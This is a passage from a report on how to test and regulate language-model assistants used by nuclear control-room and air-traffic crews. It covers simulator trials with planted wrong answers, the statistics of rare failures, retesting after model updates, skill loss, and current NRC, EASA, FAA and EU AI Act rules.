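- how long the crew takes to find the error, reach a decision and notice an unrelated alarm
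- how heavy the crew rates its workload after each scenario
- what the crew finally does, with dangerous mistakes counting for more.

A crew can notice an error too late to act on it, or miss the error and still decide correctly because it looked up the limit out of habit. Testers should therefore record whether and when the crew notices the error, what it decides, and when it doesn't consult the assistant. If crews can decide before seeing the advice, testers can use the two measures of appropriate reliance to check whether crews change their minds at the right times.

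Crews should know that the assistant can make mistakes, but not where mistakes have been inserted for the trial. Instructors should reveal these only after the last scenario, because a crew that learns it accepted one will probably check everything for the rest of the day. A trial lasting a few days can't reproduce the effect of months of correct answers, so the plant should repeat the trial with crews who have used the assistant for at least six months.

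In tests with air traffic controllers, testers would measure times in seconds and record how close aircraft came to each other. One of the planted errors could be an expired heading.

This is close to what nuclear regulators already expect of a new control room. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), both human factors psychologists at the NRC, describe trials with realistic scenarios, a broad sample of conditions and close observation of crews. They include abnormal events but don't mention deliberately giving crews wrong advice, which a trial of a language model has to add.

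Finding enough crews is the main practical difficulty. If all 12 crews see both wrong answers and catch 18 of the 24, the detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 90%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because two results from the same crew aren't independent. To tell a screen with a 75% detection rate from one with 90%, testers would need about 100 wrong answers with each screen. Plants that use the same assistant should therefore pool their results.

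Crews already use the simulator for regular retraining. Under the new US rules in 10 CFR Part 53 (eCFR), many operators must take a full requalification exam at least every 24 months. The trial should take place during training, not the exam, because the rules forbid anything that could affect how consistently a plant administers the exam.

### Why rare errors are hard to test

A long run without failures proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

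p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. With one failure, it could be about 1.6%. The table assumes a crew gets through ten answers an hour in the simulator.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 hours |
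| 1 in a million | 3 million | 34 years, day and night |

The trials also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Three hundred rewordings of one question mostly test the same page of the same procedure. If answers come in groups of m that tend to succeed or fail together, a common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the correlation within a group. Suppose ten crews each see 30 answers and r is 0.1. The 300 answers are then worth about 77 independent ones, and a perfect result still allows a failure rate of about 4%. A perfect result also gives the testers no way to estimate r, so they have to assume a value.

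Planted errors save a lot of time. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time would need about 1,200 answers to produce 24 errors by itself. Testers can then examine the model and the crew separately and combine the results:

share of answers with an uncaught error = share of wrong answers × share of those that the crew misses.

Suppose the assistant answers 3,000 varied questions in an automatic test without a mistake, so its error rate is probably below 0.1%. The crews in the simulator caught 18 of 24 planted errors, so they probably miss fewer than 47% of errors. Multiplying the two limits gives an upper limit of about one uncaught error in 2,100 answers.

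That estimate is probably too favourable. Operators under pressure may word their questions in ways the test didn't include, and the model's natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Crews in the trial also met errors more often than they would in service, which may have kept them alert. Even if the estimate were accurate, one in 2,100 is far higher than the one in a million that Bye gives for nuclear process control, so protection against a severe accident still has to come from the limits on what the tool can do.

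### When the model, prompt or documents change

A test result applies to one version of the system, and developers may change a language model several times a year. The tests to repeat depend on what changed:

| Change | Possible new error | Repeat at least |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Drops a condition that the old model kept | All prepared questions |
| Prompt | "Answer briefly" removes a warning about missing data | Questions with missing data, and a broad sample of the rest |
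| Documents | The search returns an old revision | Questions about every changed page, and a sample of the rest |
| Screen layout | A longer answer pushes the source out of view | Trial with crews |

A new model can score better overall and still make errors the old one didn't. Suppose the old model gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. If the old model also missed three of those 15, the other 12 errors are new. Testers should compare the versions question by question and tell crews about the new errors.

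Boring and colleagues suggest that a minor update to an established model may need only a few tests. This is sensible if the plant decides what counts as minor. The developer's version number reflects the size of the software change, and even a small one can greatly alter the model's answers. The plant should first run the full set of prepared questions, which takes little effort because it is automatic, and then decide whether to bring in crews. It also needs a contract that prohibits the supplier from changing the model without notice.

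Crews should take part in testing again if the tool makes new kinds of errors or if operators will use it for more urgent decisions. They should also take part if the tool becomes much more accurate, because people check less when they rarely find a mistake.

### Declining checks and lost skill

How much approval a tool needs may depend on whether operators keep checking its output. In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposed that a tool might not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. The distinction makes sense, but a tool can come to need qualification without any change to its software if people stop checking its output.

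A plant can track this by measuring the share of required checks in which operators open the source, the time they spend on each check and how often they overrule the assistant. If these figures fall, the next simulator session should include planted errors. The plant should also track how often crews use the assistant. Boring and colleagues cite research suggesting that failures can lead to long-term distrust, which would leave a tool unused even after its faults were fixed.

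Records have to last long enough to show a trend. Under the *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which covers the FAA, the department keeps generative AI prompts and outputs for seven days and then deletes them automatically. Staff must move any official records to another system before then. If the FAA gave traffic managers a language model, it would need to treat their questions, the answers and the resulting decisions as records. Otherwise, this information might be gone when investigators look into a bad reroute two weeks later.

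Loss of skill is harder to detect because it doesn't show while the assistant is working. Morrow and Hughes Green warn that operators can lose skills they rarely use, and recommend regular practice in realistic simulations. A plant should time its crews on a few tasks before it introduces the assistant, to have a baseline for later tests. If crews took three minutes to find the right procedure for an unfamiliar alarm before the introduction, and take five minutes without the assistant a year later, they have probably lost some skill.

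Part 53 also requires a programme to keep operators proficient in their duties on shift. Plants could use this programme to schedule sessions without the assistant, although the rule doesn't specify which tools operators must be able to work without.

### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, Part 53 took effect on April 29, 2026, as an optional route for licensing new reactors, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. It is binding on companies that choose it. Existing plants hold licences under older rules.

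Several of its requirements are relevant to an assistant. A plant's design must reflect "state-of-the-art human factors engineering principles". The control room must directly indicate whether important relief valves are open or closed, which the one at Three Mile Island did not do. Operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from where they are. The shift must also have access to engineering expertise for situations that procedures and training don't cover. The rule defines this expertise as familiarity with the plant and either a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence, so a company can't count a language model as its engineer.

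NRC staff review designs using two guidance documents. NUREG-0711, from 2012, sets out the review procedure. NUREG-0700 contains detailed guidelines for displays, alarms and controls. Its fourth revision, which the NRC published in January 2026, has a section on automation but none on AI.

More change is likely. On July 1, the NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive update of reactor licensing in decades. The announcement did not mention human factors or AI. In October, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major one completed under the same presidential order, so the July package was still a proposal then.

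International nuclear guidance is voluntary. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 2025, includes language models among the relevant technologies and has a section on human factors. It doesn't represent a consensus of the agency's member states.

In an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project, regulators, plant licensees and technologists worked through a mock safety case for software that detects anomalies in live plant data, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They concluded that an explanation from the AI isn't enough when the safety consequences are high, and suggested checking its output against fixed rules or a physics model. The software wasn't a language model, but the conclusion applies to one as well.

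Europe is furthest along in aviation, although its detailed rules aren't final. In November 2025, EASA proposed general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March and that, as of September, the agency hadn't published its responses or a second proposal for individual fields of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reports that the first proposal leaves generative AI for later. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its broader technical guidance, which adds other AI techniques and more autonomous systems.

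The US equivalent is less detailed. Weitering (2024) reported in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a 31-page plan that the agency treats as a "living document", with no dates for AI milestones. The transport department's policy, which probably applies to SMART, is mandatory for the department's staff and requires human oversight and monitoring. But the published text, headed August 26, still has the placeholder "JULY XX, 2026" as its effective date.

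Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency and can disregard or override the output. In aviation, the article takes effect mainly through EASA, whose proposal responds to the part of the act that contains it. At a nuclear plant, the article would probably cover AI that serves as a safety component, but not an ordinary document search.

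Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since teaching students about it reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's study. A crew trial would be much better evidence that oversight works than a training certificate.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR Part 53 | Yes, for reactors licensed under it | Not mentioned in the human factors requirements |
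| NUREG-0700 and NUREG-0711 | No, guidance for NRC reviews | No section on AI in NUREG-0700; NUREG-0711 predates them |
| IAEA report | No | Mentioned |
| OECD nuclear exercise | No | Not the subject |
| EASA's 2025 proposal | Not yet | Left for later |
| FAA roadmap | No | Covers AI in general |
| US transport department policy | Yes, for the department's staff, though the effective date is unclear | Has a rule on generative AI records |
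| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems, in phases | Covers any high-risk AI |

### Do existing rules suffice?

In November 2026, the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas where more guidance could help. It based this view on an October 2024 assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. There is a good case for the view, because most of the requirements specify what has to happen at a plant regardless of the technology, and a full trial with crews can expose problems with an AI assistant as well as with the placement of a dial.

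The case for additions seems to rest on the same assessment. The Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis for the NRC, found potential gaps in 71 guides, according to Nuclear Engineering International. One group of gaps concerns training and human factors, such as whether operators should still train for tasks that AI has taken over. The institute thought new guides on shared issues might be more practical than amending each existing guide.

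In its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, asks the government to keep the current human factors rules as a minimum and add guidelines for AI, including a standard for testing people and AI together. That standard was still a draft in January.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about pilot training, a European pilots' association goes further and calls systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision. If applied to advice for controllers, this standard would probably rule out language models. Checking the output against other software, as the participants in the OECD exercise suggested, seems more workable.

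The existing nuclear rules probably allow a regulator to demand a trial with crews, but they give reviewers no standard for how many wrong and incomplete answers to deliberately include in the trial, which model updates require a new one, or how far crews' checking may decline before the plant has to act. It is also unclear at what point a shift crew's use of a search tool bought for engineers makes it control room equipment. A short guide could settle these points without a new set of rules for AI. It would stay current longer if it covered any tool that gives fluent advice and can be wrong, regardless of the type of model.
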